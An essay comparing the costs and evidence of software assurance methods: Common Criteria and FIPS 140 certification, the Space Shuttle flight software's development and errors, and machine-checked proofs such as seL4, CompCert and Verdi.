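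Common Criteria evaluations traditionally have an Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7. The table condenses a summary in *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

| Level | What the evaluation involves |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent tests against a specification, and a look at the user guidance |
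| EAL2 | A low to moderate level of independent assurance |
| EAL3 | Spot checks of the vendor's tests, and evidence that the vendor looked for obvious vulnerabilities |
| EAL4 | An independent search for obvious vulnerabilities |
| EAL5 | A rigorous development process, and resistance to moderately capable attackers |
| EAL6 | Resistance to highly capable attackers |
| EAL7 | A formal design, and independent confirmation of all the vendor's test results |

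The United States has since dropped the levels. Its evaluators now use *protection profiles*, which set the same requirements and tests for every product of a given type. Much of the world still uses the levels. The European Union has its own scheme based on the Common Criteria, EUCC, under a 2024 regulation.

A high level gives little assurance if the target leaves out important threats. A bank could certify its payment system against a target that covers only logins and encryption, and no evaluator would have to try Alice's transfer of −100 dollars. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a real network camera whose certification assumed that attackers could never connect a device to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network connection.

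### Prices by level

GAO collected prices and durations of EAL2 to EAL4 evaluations from laboratories. Its charts end at $350,000 and 25 months, so no evaluation in the sample cost more or took longer. The University of Texas at Austin lecture slides *Common Criteria Evaluations* give $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months for EAL2, and $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years for EAL4. Patel and Janovsky et al. are less specific, but also put the price in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and the time at months to years.

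Laboratories measure these durations from when they sign a contract, while vendors measure them from when they decide to seek a certificate. According to GAO, vendors took an average of six months between those two points to prepare the documents, so an EAL2 evaluation that takes the laboratory four to six months could take the vendor 10 to 12. In FCW's *GAO* (2006), a Cisco manager complained that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved.

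The cost of EAL6 certification is usually quoted per line of code. *Proof Statistics*, a web page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, mentions an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line without giving its origin. At that rate, certifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C would cost $8.7 million. The rate is nearly three times the $362 per line that seL4's developers reported for the whole project, including the proof. The group has an obvious interest in this comparison. The rule also circulates as $10,000 per line, a misprint that the seL4 developers later corrected.

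The next table applies these prices to the invented 5,000-line payment module. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the team's ten person-months of design and writing cost about $167,000.

| Level | Price of evaluation | Ratio to design and writing |
|---|---|---|
| EAL2 | $100,000–170,000 | 0.6–1.0 |
| EAL4 | $300,000–750,000 | 1.8–4.5 |
| EAL6, by the rule of thumb | $5 million | 30 |

The first two rows leave out the vendor's own work. If one person spent six months on the documents, that would add 0.6 to each ratio. But the ratios would be far lower for a large product, because the price at these levels doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of code. Certifying a million-line operating system at EAL4 for $750,000 would cost 75 cents a line. The $1,000 rule therefore can't be used to estimate costs at the lower levels, and it is weak evidence even for EAL6.

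### FIPS 140 and its queue

Under FIPS 140, an accredited laboratory tests the module and sends a report to NIST, the US standards agency, which reviews it and issues the certificate. NIST charges $16,000 to $19,000 for a full submission in 2026, depending on which of four security levels the vendor wants. The lowest level cost $8,000 in 2019. NIST charges another $3,000 to $4,000 if the report is complex or badly written, and $5,500 for a separate review of the module's source of random numbers. The vendor also pays the laboratory, and NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) tells vendors to ask each laboratory for its prices.

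*FIPS 140-3*, a guide by the security vendor Keyfactor, estimates that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months. Until recently, much of that time was spent waiting. The website sec-certs, built by Janovsky and colleagues, keeps daily copies of NIST's list of modules under review. Its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel network module shows at least 341 days on the list up to May 2026, the first 250 of them before NIST began the review. The entry for an Amazon security chip shows 377 days, including 301 waiting for the review to begin.

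The backlog built up after NIST introduced a new version of the standard, FIPS 140-3. NIST began accepting modules for review under it in 2022, but Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* counted only 19 completed validations around early 2024. That February, NIST decided to give provisional certificates to modules submitted before 2024.

The queue is now much shorter. It held 244 modules on 24 July 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), and 181 on 30 November, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. Of the 172 whose status NIST shows, it was reviewing 69, and 52 were back with laboratories that had to answer its comments. Only 13 were waiting for a review to start, and nine of these had waited less than five weeks. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been waiting since 2025, perhaps because NIST doesn't begin until the laboratory has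 paid.

Reviews can still be slow. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and more than six months later NIST was still working through the comments on it. Some vendors also have to wait before they can submit a module. Version 1.26 of the programming language Go shipped with a new cryptographic module that had passed its algorithm and functional tests, but Geomys, the firm that maintains the module, couldn't submit it until NIST had certified its source of random numbers.

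The deadline for the old standard made these delays expensive. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date when the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates would move to a "historical" list. Allison, in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, explains that the modules keep running, but federal agencies should not include them in new purchases. Allison's employer sells Linux systems and had its own module in the queue. A vendor could therefore lose new federal sales even though nobody had found anything wrong with its code. Under a policy in NIST's *2016-2014 Notices*, certificates normally last five years, and vendors must start and pay again if validation takes more than two years.

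### Documents, and a few fixes

US officials told GAO that nearly every product had flaws and that each of these evaluations led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory had found mistakes in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated.

If the average of two to three fixes holds at every level, each fix costs $33,000 to $85,000 at EAL2 and $100,000 to $375,000 at EAL4. Open-source audits cost about $29,000 for each high- or medium-severity finding that developers fixed, and some of the fixes GAO counted were probably for less serious flaws. Certification therefore looks like poor value if it is judged only by the flaws it gets fixed. Vendors can also pass by removing a faulty function from the security target instead of fixing it.

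The documents have some value of their own. Nine of the 18 agencies that told GAO about their experience with evaluated products said the process had given them thorough and accurate documentation. Six of seven vendors said evaluation had improved how they develop software. But Patel describes setup guides so poor that the evaluator had to reset the device to factory settings and start over. The secure settings are often in a separate supplement that the customer's administrators never see, so a customer who follows the ordinary manual may be running a configuration that nobody evaluated.

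Buyers may also expect the laboratory to test against a more determined attacker than it does. In evaluations against a protection profile, the laboratory searches public sources for known vulnerabilities that might affect the product and tests whether they do. It assumes an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. An attack that needed only a small hole in the case and a paperclip defeated one certified device for entering card PINs.

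### One version, in one configuration

A certificate covers a specific version of the product. When the vendor releases a security patch, customers must either install it and run an uncertified version or keep running code with a known vulnerability. If a vendor releases a new version every week and evaluation takes a year, the certified version is about 52 releases old when the certificate arrives. In GAO's survey, 10 of 18 agencies complained that the evaluated versions were not the latest ones.

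Both schemes have shortcuts for small changes. NIST charges $2,500 instead of the full fee to review a module that a vendor has changed to fix a published vulnerability. Under the Common Criteria, a vendor can ask for a maintenance update, which extends the certificate to a slightly changed product. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such updates for products with known vulnerabilities. One fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier. According to several others, a flaw lay outside the security target, but the reasons were given only in a confidential report. *Chain of trust* (2024), a later study of certificates, found that some vendors had responded to a vulnerability by narrowing what the certificate covered.

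Patel sees no workable way yet to certify software that changes continuously. One proposal is to certify the process that produces the releases and spot-check some of them, and another is to certify a small core that rarely changes. Either would give customers less assurance about the version they run.

### ROCA

The best-known failure of certification involved chips certified at high levels. An RSA key pair, used to sign and encrypt data, depends on two large secret prime numbers. A software library from the chip maker Infineon generated primes of a special form, which left far fewer possible keys than there should have been. In 2017, researchers showed that an attack they called ROCA could work out a private key from the public one. The evaluations had covered resistance to highly capable attackers, but nobody had spotted the weakness.

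Certificates could have helped people to find out which products were affected. Janovsky and colleagues describe how this failed in Estonia, where citizens vote online with identity cards that contained the faulty library. In June 2017, an Austrian company's incident report went to all EU members. It named two products and the firm that had assembled them, but not Infineon. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections. Following the references between certificates wouldn't have been enough, because the Estonian cards used a different certified chip with the same library. An investigator had to know to search for the library itself. When the researchers searched for it with their tool, they found 16 certificates directly linked to the flaw and another 119 that referred to them.

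### Does a higher level mean fewer flaws?

Janovsky and colleagues also tried to match 5,356 certificates to products in the US government's database of published vulnerabilities. They found at least one vulnerability for 362 certificates, or about 7%. The true share is probably much higher, since their method could match only 13% of the certificates to any product. Of the vulnerabilities they found, 59% became public after certification. The rest were already public, although the vendor may have patched some of them in the certified version. Buffer overflows were the most common type, and the mix of types resembled that in open-source software.

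They then used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to test whether products with higher levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. The correlation between level and number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the correlation between level and average severity was −0.28. Janovsky and colleagues call the links with severity strong, but level accounts for only about 8% of the variation in severity ranks. Even this may not be an effect of certification, because different types of product tend to seek different levels. The analysis also leaves out smartcards, which often have high levels but whose makers rarely report flaws to the database.

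### The case for certificates

In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro, one of the scheme's main critics, accepted that evaluation was no worse than any other inspection process but said it was not cost-effective. Whether it is cost-effective depends partly on how many customers share the cost. For a product with 1,000 customers, a $170,000 evaluation comes to $170 each, which is too little for any of them to commission a useful audit. Other countries recognise the certificate, so the vendor can often avoid paying for a new evaluation in each one.

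Certificates also give buyers a common baseline. Eleven agencies told GAO that evaluated products had helped them decide what to buy. A government can use a protection profile to write down what it needs before vendors make their claims, which limits the vendors' freedom to choose easy requirements. Few individual customers could persuade a vendor to open its design documents to an outside laboratory, but US policy has required evaluated products for new purchases in national security systems since July 2002.

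The laboratories have the same conflict of interest as private auditors, since the vendor chooses and pays them. Unlike in an ordinary audit, government reviewers check the laboratory's work, but they see its evidence more than the product. In 2006, GAO recommended that the US programme consider publishing totals of the flaws that evaluations find and fix. Officials had not collected these figures because of confidentiality agreements between laboratories and vendors, so buyers could not compare what the evaluations found with what they cost.

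## What did the Space Shuttle's flight software cost to make reliable?

The Space Shuttle's flight software has a much fuller public record than certified security products, whose certifiers rarely publish what they find. NASA's contractors logged their errors and the causes for decades, and outside reviewers published the budgets.

### Four copies and a backup

The Shuttle was unstable in flight, and no mechanical links connected the pilot's controls to its control surfaces. In SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross*, an engineer who managed part of the software says 120 milliseconds without control could be enough to lose the vehicle.

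Four computers therefore ran the same program, which IBM wrote. According to the NASA history *Computers in Spaceflight*, each computer signalled the others at set points in the program and waited up to 4 milliseconds for their replies. If a computer replied late or sent the wrong signal, the others stopped accepting its signals. All four also sent commands to the machinery that steered the Shuttle, so three working computers could physically overpower a faulty one.

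This arrangement protected the crew against broken hardware, but a defect in the program would affect all four computers at once. A fifth computer therefore carried a smaller backup program, which another company, Rockwell, wrote separately. The crew could switch to it by pressing a button. The US National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) points out that both programs followed the same requirements and algorithms, so the backup offered no protection if those were wrong. John Garman, who worked on the software at NASA, thought the backup had probably done more harm than good. He felt it took pressure off the primary program's developers, because the crew's survival no longer depended on their work alone.

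### How a change got into the software

*They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) reports that about a third of the work took place before anyone wrote code. NASA and its contractor first agreed in writing on exactly what the new code should do. To let the Shuttle navigate by GPS, programmers had to change 6,366 lines of code, and the specification for that change ran to 2,500 pages.

The programmers inspected and tested their own code, then passed it to a verification group with separate managers. The verifiers treated the code as untested and wrote their own tests from the requirements, with 1,020 tests for the first flight. They could also argue that a requirement was wrong. *Computers in Spaceflight* says that the verification group had slightly under half as many people as the development group and used 35% of the software budget. Code reading by both groups produced more than half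 of all error reports.

For each error, a database recorded how it entered the program, how it got past every earlier check, and whether similar errors might have escaped in the same way. For example, the Shuttle's robot arm once stopped moving in a training simulation because of a rounding mistake. The group searched the rest of the program and found eight places with the same kind of calculation. Seven were harmless, but the eighth, in the routine that pointed the main antenna, could have cut off contact with the ground at a critical moment. The group also predicted how many errors each new version should contain. If its checks found fewer, it investigated, since a low count could mean careless checking.

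After the Challenger accident in 1986, an outside panel objected that IBM was checking its own software. NASA responded in 1988 by hiring another company, Intermetrics, to check it independently. By 1992 this work cost $3.2 million a year, about 3% of the total software budget, and NASA planned to cancel it. The National Research Council advised against canceling the work, and NASA kept it.

Intermetrics had found seven errors in emergency procedures that could have destroyed the Shuttle or killed the crew. It had also reported four equally serious problems between the primary and backup programs, though some of these may be the same errors. Its work had cost $3.2 million a year since 1988, or at least $1.3 million to $2 million for each serious error found. NASA formally accepted six of the seven emergency-procedure errors as risks instead of fixing them immediately.

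### The price per line

NASA first expected the software to cost $20 million but spent about $200 million. *Computers in Spaceflight* attributes the increase to more than 2,000 changes to the requirements between 1975 and the first flight in 1981. The $200 million comes to about $400 per line if the two programs were already as long as they were in 1993.

NASA then paid every year to maintain and update the software. Published budgets for this cover different parts of the work.

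| What the budget covers | Yearly spending | Lines of flight code | Spending per line per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole process, around 1992 | at least $100 million | 490,000 | $204 |
| Development contractors, around 1992 | $60 million | 490,000 | $122 |
| Group that wrote the primary program, 1996 | $35 million | 420,000 | $83 |

Even at the lowest rate and before adjusting for inflation, five years of upkeep cost more per line than the entire seL4 project, including its proof. The 1996 group had 260 people, or one for every 1,600 lines. At that ratio, the hypothetical 5,000-line payment module would need three people permanently, although it took only ten person-months to design and write.

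These figures depend on which code is counted. The tools for building and testing the flight software had more than a million lines of code. If the same budget also paid to maintain those tools, including their code would cut the cost per line by more than two-thirds.

Most lines also stayed the same from year to year, so the cost per changed line is a useful measure. According to NASA, updates changed 151,800 lines between 1983 and 1991, or about 17,000 a year. If spending was $100 million a year throughout, each changed line cost about $5,900. In the two busiest years, when updates changed a total of 60,000 lines, the cost was about $3,300 per line. Part of this money went on testing and preparing the software for individual missions, so changing a line cost somewhat less than these figures.

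The budget also gives a rough ratio of spending on checking to spending on everything else. If verification still took 35% of the $60 million that NASA paid the developers, it cost $21 million. The laboratory where NASA tested the software with real flight hardware cost another $24 million, and Intermetrics cost $3.2 million. Checking therefore cost about $48 million and everything else $39 million, a ratio of 1.2. The true ratio was higher, because the $39 million includes the programmers' own inspections and tests. Even so, the share spent on checking looks similar to civil aviation's. The software was so expensive per line because NASA also paid for very detailed design work.

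Fishman calls the group one of the most expensive in the country per line, but gives no price for commercial software. He compares errors instead. The last three versions of the Shuttle program had one error each, while he says, without giving a source, that a commercial program of similar complexity would have 5,000. That is 12 errors per 1,000 lines, about what inspectors at Lucent found in new code, so it may be too high for a finished product. If it were ten times too high, the commercial program would still have 500 errors.

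### The errors that got through

Fishman also calls the software "bug-free", which is an exaggeration because his count could include only the errors people had already found. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, gives a longer history from his own work on the program. Before the first flight, engineers found 2,764 errors in versions that had already gone to test laboratories and crew simulators. Orr estimates that about 55 could have been fatal. When Challenger was lost five years after the first flight, more than 300 errors remained, and finding them took another 25 years.

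On 10 April 1981, a fault delayed the Shuttle's first launch. About 20 minutes before lift-off, astronauts and technicians tried to start the backup program and failed. In a paper excerpted by the NASA Office of Logic Design, Garman explains that the backup could not have started properly while the primary program was already running on the other four computers. The Shuttle flew two days later. The backup had to follow the primary computers' work closely, but the primary program did urgent tasks first, whereas the backup gave each task a fixed time slot. Adding the backup had therefore made timing errors between the two programs possible.

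That September, the crew of the second flight was simulating an emergency landing in Spain when all four primary computers froze. In the simulation, the third engine had failed about one second after the second one. A routine that controlled the fuel supply had to restart before it had finished, and it didn't reset the number that determined which step it ran. The computers jumped to an unrelated part of the program and entered an endless loop. The backup took over successfully, but the first crew had already flown with this error.

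IBM then searched for other routines that could fail if interrupted. It missed a potentially fatal error in the same fuel-supply software, which remained for about 24 more flights until a code review found it in 1986. According to Orr, someone had apparently looked at the right variable during the search and explained the problem away.

Another error came from a confusion of units. In 1982, programmers replaced a fixed limit of 0.05 g with a value that NASA could set for each mission. NASA's requirements used feet per second squared, in which 0.05 g is 1.61. Nobody converted the number, so the program used a limit of 1.61 g. The change had been inspected but not tested, because it seemed so simple. Crew training exposed the error before the software flew.

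In 1984, IBM warned NASA that the commands for separating the booster rockets might be badly timed. Engineers expected the hardware to handle this, but a test hours before the planned launch showed that it would not. The events that caused the problem had a 1 in 6 chance of occurring together. Two months earlier, the same mission had come within six seconds of lift-off with this error on board.

None of the known potentially fatal errors took effect in flight. The National Research Council counted eight such errors in software that had flown, while Orr lists seven. Twelve less serious errors occurred during flights, and three of these threatened a mission's goals.

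NASA's later risk assessment put the chance that a software error would destroy the Shuttle during ascent at 1 in 4,400 per flight. The chance of losing it for any reason was 1 in 90, so software accounted for about 2% of the risk. Flight experience alone could not have confirmed a risk this small. By the formula for failure-free tests, the Shuttle's 135 flights without a software disaster show, with 99% confidence, only that the risk was below about 1 in 30 per flight.

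### What the 1993 reviewers criticised

The National Research Council considered the software and its development process excellent on the whole. The Council's main technical criticism was that inspectors compared the code with the requirements but rarely asked whether the requirements were right.

In May 1992, the crew of the Shuttle Endeavour was trying to reach a stranded communications satellite when the program failed to calculate the necessary engine firings. It stored the Shuttle's position and speed with more digits than the limits it compared them with, so the calculation never reached an answer. Ground staff had to send up a suitable value. The requirements had specified this mismatch in precision, so IBM was right to say that it had coded the software properly and that the software had passed every test.

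Intermetrics had come close to finding this fault. It had built a tool that identified more than 3,400 places where the program mixed the two levels of precision. To save money, NASA limited the detailed follow-up to functions it considered critical to safety, which did not include this calculation. The reviewers used the case to argue that independent checkers should not get their budget and instructions from the managers whose software they check.

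The reviewers also found that inspections paid little attention to rare conditions, such as several failures at once. One study they cite estimated that better handling of such cases could have prevented more than half of the failures that appeared in late testing. In 1979, another contractor listed 38 ways the software might endanger the Shuttle, but by 1992 the developers seemed unaware of the list. Fishman describes 40,000 pages of specifications, but the reviewers found that staff passed on much of the knowledge about how to do the work by word of mouth.

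### What other projects could copy

The developers had one customer, one product and a budget that was small by NASA's standards, but their requirements changed more than people often assume. More than half of the primary program's modules changed during the first 12 flights. NASA managed this by making changes slowly. A board reviewed every proposed change, and in the early 1980s a new requirement took an average of two years to go into use. Each yearly update took about 28 months to develop and test, so work on several updates overlapped.

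Continuity of staff probably helped, though it is hard to say how much. Many of the programmers Fishman met had worked on the Shuttle for years. But Orr (2010) says in *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy* that morale and an unstable workforce were problems, especially from 1993 to 1998. Fishman visited during that period and still found very low error rates. The tools changed little by comparison, since NASA developed and tested the software in one facility and its predecessor from 1972 to 2011, according to Mangieri, Garman and Vice.

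A company that updates its software every week could not wait two years for a change. An AI agent working at the pace assumed for the payment module would write 17,000 lines, the Shuttle's average yearly volume of changes, in about 31 hours. Checking and documenting those lines through NASA's process, at $5,900 per line, would cost roughly $100 million.

NASA could also rely on trained crews to avoid known errors. *Computers in Spaceflight* reports that by June 1983 more than 200 pages described exceptions in the software, and the crew carried a list of the most important ones. Warning the pilots was sometimes safer than making a late repair. A bank can't protect itself this way, because a customer like Alice, who tries to transfer −100 dollars, is looking for the inputs that the instructions tell people to avoid.

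Fishman argues that the group's most important practices are not expensive. This is hard to believe of a specification with a page for every two and a half lines of code, but more plausible of the error database. A small team can record how each serious defect escaped detection and search for others like it. One such search, in the case of the robot arm, found an error more dangerous than the original.

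## How much effort does a machine-checked proof take when people write it?

NASA's inspectors and testers could examine only some of the ways the Shuttle software might behave, whereas a machine-checked proof covers all of them. Klein, Andronick and colleagues illustrate the difference in *seL4* with a line of code that divides the smaller of two whole numbers by the larger. Testing it with 4 and 2, then with 8 and 16, runs every part of the code without a failure, but it still crashes whenever the larger number is zero. Anyone trying to prove the code correct would find this bug, because they would have to show that the code never divides by zero.

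Their own proof is of seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has unrestricted access to the computer, so a single defect in it can endanger every other program. The group, at the Australian research institute NICTA, completed its proof of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C in July 2009 and later published how much effort each part of the work had taken.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. They differ in detail, as the *scheduler*, the part that decides which program runs next, shows:

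- The *abstract specification* covers what the kernel does but not how. Its scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run, or leave the processor idle.
- The *executable specification* also covers how. Its scheduler searches a set of queues, from the highest priority to the lowest, and picks the first program that is ready.
- In the C code, the queues are linked lists in memory, which the programmers tuned for speed.

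A detailed description *refines* a more abstract one if it behaves only in ways that the abstract one allows. For example, if an abstract scheduler may pick any ready program, a detailed one may pick the ready program with the highest priority, but not a program that is still waiting for data.

To prove refinement, the team defined a relation $R(\sigma, s)$, which holds when the abstract state $\sigma$ and the detailed state $s$ describe the same situation. It then had to show, for every possible step from $s$ to $s'$, that

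$$R(\sigma, s) \text{ and } s \to s' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{some } \sigma' \text{ exists with } \sigma \to \sigma' \text{ and } R(\sigma', s').$$

Whenever the detailed kernel takes a step, the abstract one must have a permitted step that ends in a matching state. If the two start in matching states, they stay matched however long the kernel runs. The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. The proof lets user programs do anything, so it also covers malicious ones.

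Proving *invariants*, facts that hold before and after every kernel operation, took 80% of the eight person-years that the team spent linking the two specifications. For example, the scheduler's queues repeat information from the kernel's record of each program, and the two must always agree. The team had to prove this for the whole kernel, because a stray write anywhere could corrupt a queue.

### Person-years and dollars

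According to *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years to design, write, document and test, and its correctness proof took 20.5. Of those 20.5 person-years, 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, 11 into proofs about seL4, and the remaining 0.5 into the specifications.

| Checking effort | Person-years | Ratio to building the kernel |
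|---|---|---|
| Correctness proof, with tools | 20.5 | 9.3 |
| Correctness proof, without tools | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Predicted proof of a similar new kernel | 6 | 2.7 |
| Correctness proof, tools and all later proofs up to 2014 | 29 | 13.2 |

The ratio of 2.7 is the team's prediction of what it could achieve with the experience it had gained. The figures for the correctness proof are rough estimates, which the team considered conservative. The team analysed its hours week by week only for some of the later work.

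The whole project's cost of $362 per line comes from 22.7 person-years at about $139,000 each. Excluding the cost of the tools, the figure is about $218. Repeating the project would cost a predicted $127 per line, about an eighth of the rule-of-thumb price for high-level certification.

Comparisons with ordinary software depend on which of these totals people use. A cost-estimation program put a conventionally built kernel of this size at 4 person-years. The predicted repeat would take 8 in all, so the 2014 paper concluded that proved software takes about twice as much effort. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, put it at about five times as much, which is close to what the original 22.7 person-years would give. The five-times figure is the better guide for a team building proved software for the first time.

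An article from 2012 put the figure much higher, at 25 times the cost of a system built with no verification, testing or quality assurance. Heiser wrote on the seL4 mailing list that he had no idea where this number came from, and his NICTA colleague Toby (2015) replied with a likely explanation. People often quoted a total of around 25 person-years for seL4 at the time, and the computer scientist Andrew Tanenbaum had once suggested that a simple kernel takes about one person-year to design and write. The 25 would then come from dividing the first number by the second, which compares seL4 with a different and much simpler program.

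### What the proof found

Linking the two specifications led to about 500 changes in them, roughly half of which fixed design bugs. Some operations failed to check input from user programs, and others had side effects that broke an invariant halfway through the operation.

The team then verified the C code. Student projects, early use and testing had already exposed 16 defects in it, and the proof exposed another 144. Most were slips, such as typing errors, misread specifications, or code that nobody had updated after a change. For example, one interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the code tested for this value, but one place tested for zero. Many of these slips could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

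The 160 defects come to 18 per 1,000 lines, somewhat more than the 12 that inspectors found at Lucent. Earlier use and testing had caught only a tenth of them, but nobody had tested the kernel thoroughly, so this is weak evidence about testing in general. Proof was a slow way to find bugs. The C stage took just under three person-years, or about 40 hours for each new defect. Inspectors at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory needed 1.1 staff-hours per defect, though most of the defects they found were minor. But the proof also showed that no defects of this kind remained. As long as its assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash, overrun a buffer or get stuck in an endless loop.

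The team also found defects in carefully optimised code while trying to prove it correct. The kernel's fast route for short messages between programs originally took 224 processor cycles, but it handled a few rare cases wrongly. Adding checks for those cases raised the time to 259 cycles, and later tuning reduced it to 227.

### Security proofs on top

A kernel that meets its specification is secure only if the specification is secure. The team then proved that seL4 enforces *integrity*, meaning that a program can't change anything without permission, and *confidentiality*, meaning that it can't read or infer information without permission. These proofs took 4.1 person-years in total.

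Proving integrity took only 7.4 person-months. The team proved it for the abstract specification, and the refinement proof guaranteed that it also held for the C code. They estimate that proving it directly for the code would have taken ten times as long.

Proving confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, because refinement doesn't automatically preserve it. If the specification lets the scheduler pick any ready program, a kernel that meets this specification could still let a secret influence the choice, and another program could learn the secret by observing when it gets to run. The team had to remove such freedom from the specification and update the existing proofs, which alone took 18.5 person-months. It also had to change seL4's scheduler, which could leak information this way. The proof exposed other leaks that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. Anyone who sets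 up a system on seL4 must configure it to close those leaks.

### Re-proving after a change

The effort of updating the proof depends much more on which invariants a change affects than on how many lines it touches.

| Change to seL4 | Time to design and write | Time to re-prove |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines existing ones | 1 day | under a week |
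| Scheduler redesign to shorten delays | not given | 9 person-months |
| Reply capabilities, under 5% of the code | not given | about 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

A small change to a verified kernel can require a lot of new proof work, as happened when the seL4 team added reply capabilities. In seL4, a *capability* is a token that gives a program the right to do something. A reply capability lets a program answer one message, and the kernel then deletes the capability. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only in a few carefully controlled places, but now it also did so during ordinary message passing, where some of the conditions for doing it safely did not hold. The team had to change existing invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel, which took 17% as much effort as the original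 proof.

Bug fixes take up much of the maintenance of ordinary software, but verified software needs few of them. Once the C code matches its specification, programmers change it to add features or make it faster, or because the specification was wrong.

### Why size matters so much

NICTA's researchers also looked for a way to predict how much effort a proof would take. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein and colleagues report that the size of each seL4 operation's abstract specification was proportional to the size of its C code, and that effort was proportional to the length of the proof. But the length of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement proved, which they measured by counting the different definitions the statement relies on.

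This pattern held in four parts of the seL4 proof and in two unrelated projects, though the constant of proportionality varied widely. The study left out definitions that appeared in a statement but not in its proof, and in most cases the pattern is much weaker when they are counted. That makes the pattern harder to use for planning, since nobody knows for certain which definitions a proof will need until it exists. A later study of about 200 collections of proofs found a good fit in only about 50, but proofs about software were prominent among the best fits.

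If the pattern holds for whole programs, it is a strong argument for small modules. Suppose a proof about a system of size $s$ takes effort $cs^2$. Splitting the system into $k$ equal modules that people can prove separately reduces the effort to

$$k \cdot c\left(\frac{s}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{cs^2}{k},$$

so ten modules would take a tenth of the effort. The saving is smaller in practice, because each module also needs a specification of how it interacts with the others. Say the system has 100 definitions and each module adds 5 for its interface. In units of $c$, the undivided system takes 10,000, ten modules take 2,250, twenty take 2,000 and fifty take 2,450. Beyond about twenty modules, the interfaces cost more than the splitting saves.

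At seL4's rate per line, excluding the effort of building tools, a proof of the invented 5,000-line payment module would take 6.6 person-years, about eight times the ten person-months the team spent on design and writing. If effort instead scales with the square of the code's size, the proof would take 3.8 person-years. Because these estimates differ so much, any quotation for a proof would be very uncertain.

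Some direct evidence suggests that modular code takes less effort to prove. Heiser reported on microkerneldude that proving two functions of a modular file system took 0.6 person-years per 1,000 lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. However, the file system's developers had also used a language designed for verification, and the two functions totalled only 500 lines. If effort grows with the square of size, code that small should take less effort per line in any language.

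*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) describes LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4. Its developers made it from many small components partly for this reason, and have left its verification for later. A kernel is hard to divide this way because nearly all of its parts depend on one another.

### A compiler and a distributed system

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program should. Donaldson counts about 6,000 lines of compiler code, 4,000 lines defining the languages it handles, and 32,000 lines of proof. That is just over five lines of proof per line of compiler code, compared with about 19 lines of refinement proof per line of C in seL4.

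Part of the difference probably comes from the programming language. CompCert's developers wrote the compiler inside the proof assistant, in a language that suits proofs, while seL4's developers had to reason about C and its pointers. Heiser estimated that stopping at the executable specification, derived from a Haskell prototype, would have saved about a third of the proof effort on seL4. But users would then have had to trust the Haskell compiler, which is ten times the size of the kernel.

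There is also unusually good evidence that CompCert's proof made a difference. According to *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), the random-testing tool Csmith found 79 bugs in the compiler GCC and 202 in LLVM, but none in the verified parts of CompCert.

Verdi is a framework for proving *distributed systems* correct, in which several servers cooperate over a network. Its main example keeps copies of the same data consistent even when some servers crash. The program and proof together have 54,000 lines, more than CompCert. This total doesn't separate proof from program, so we can't use it to calculate a ratio of proof to code.

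### What a proof takes for granted

The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code worked correctly. It took another two person-years to remove the compiler from this list by proving that the machine code matched the C code, though in 2014 this worked fully only at a lower optimisation setting, which typically made the kernel 15–25% slower. The proof also doesn't cover timing, so an attacker could still learn a secret by measuring how long something takes.

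Testers also have to assume that their chosen inputs resemble real ones and that the test machine resembles the one customers will use. Klein and colleagues describe a practical trial of seL4's assumptions on an autonomous helicopter built by Boeing. Professional attackers started with full control of a Linux system on its mission computer but couldn't break through seL4 to the rest of the computer. The same team had successfully attacked earlier versions of the programme's vehicles. The result is encouraging, but one team's failed attack is weaker evidence than the proof.

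Mistaken assumptions can cause serious failures in verified software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs across Verdi and two similar systems, IronFleet and Chapar. They read the code and tested it with damaged files and unreliable networks.

| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network and disk | 11 |
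| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

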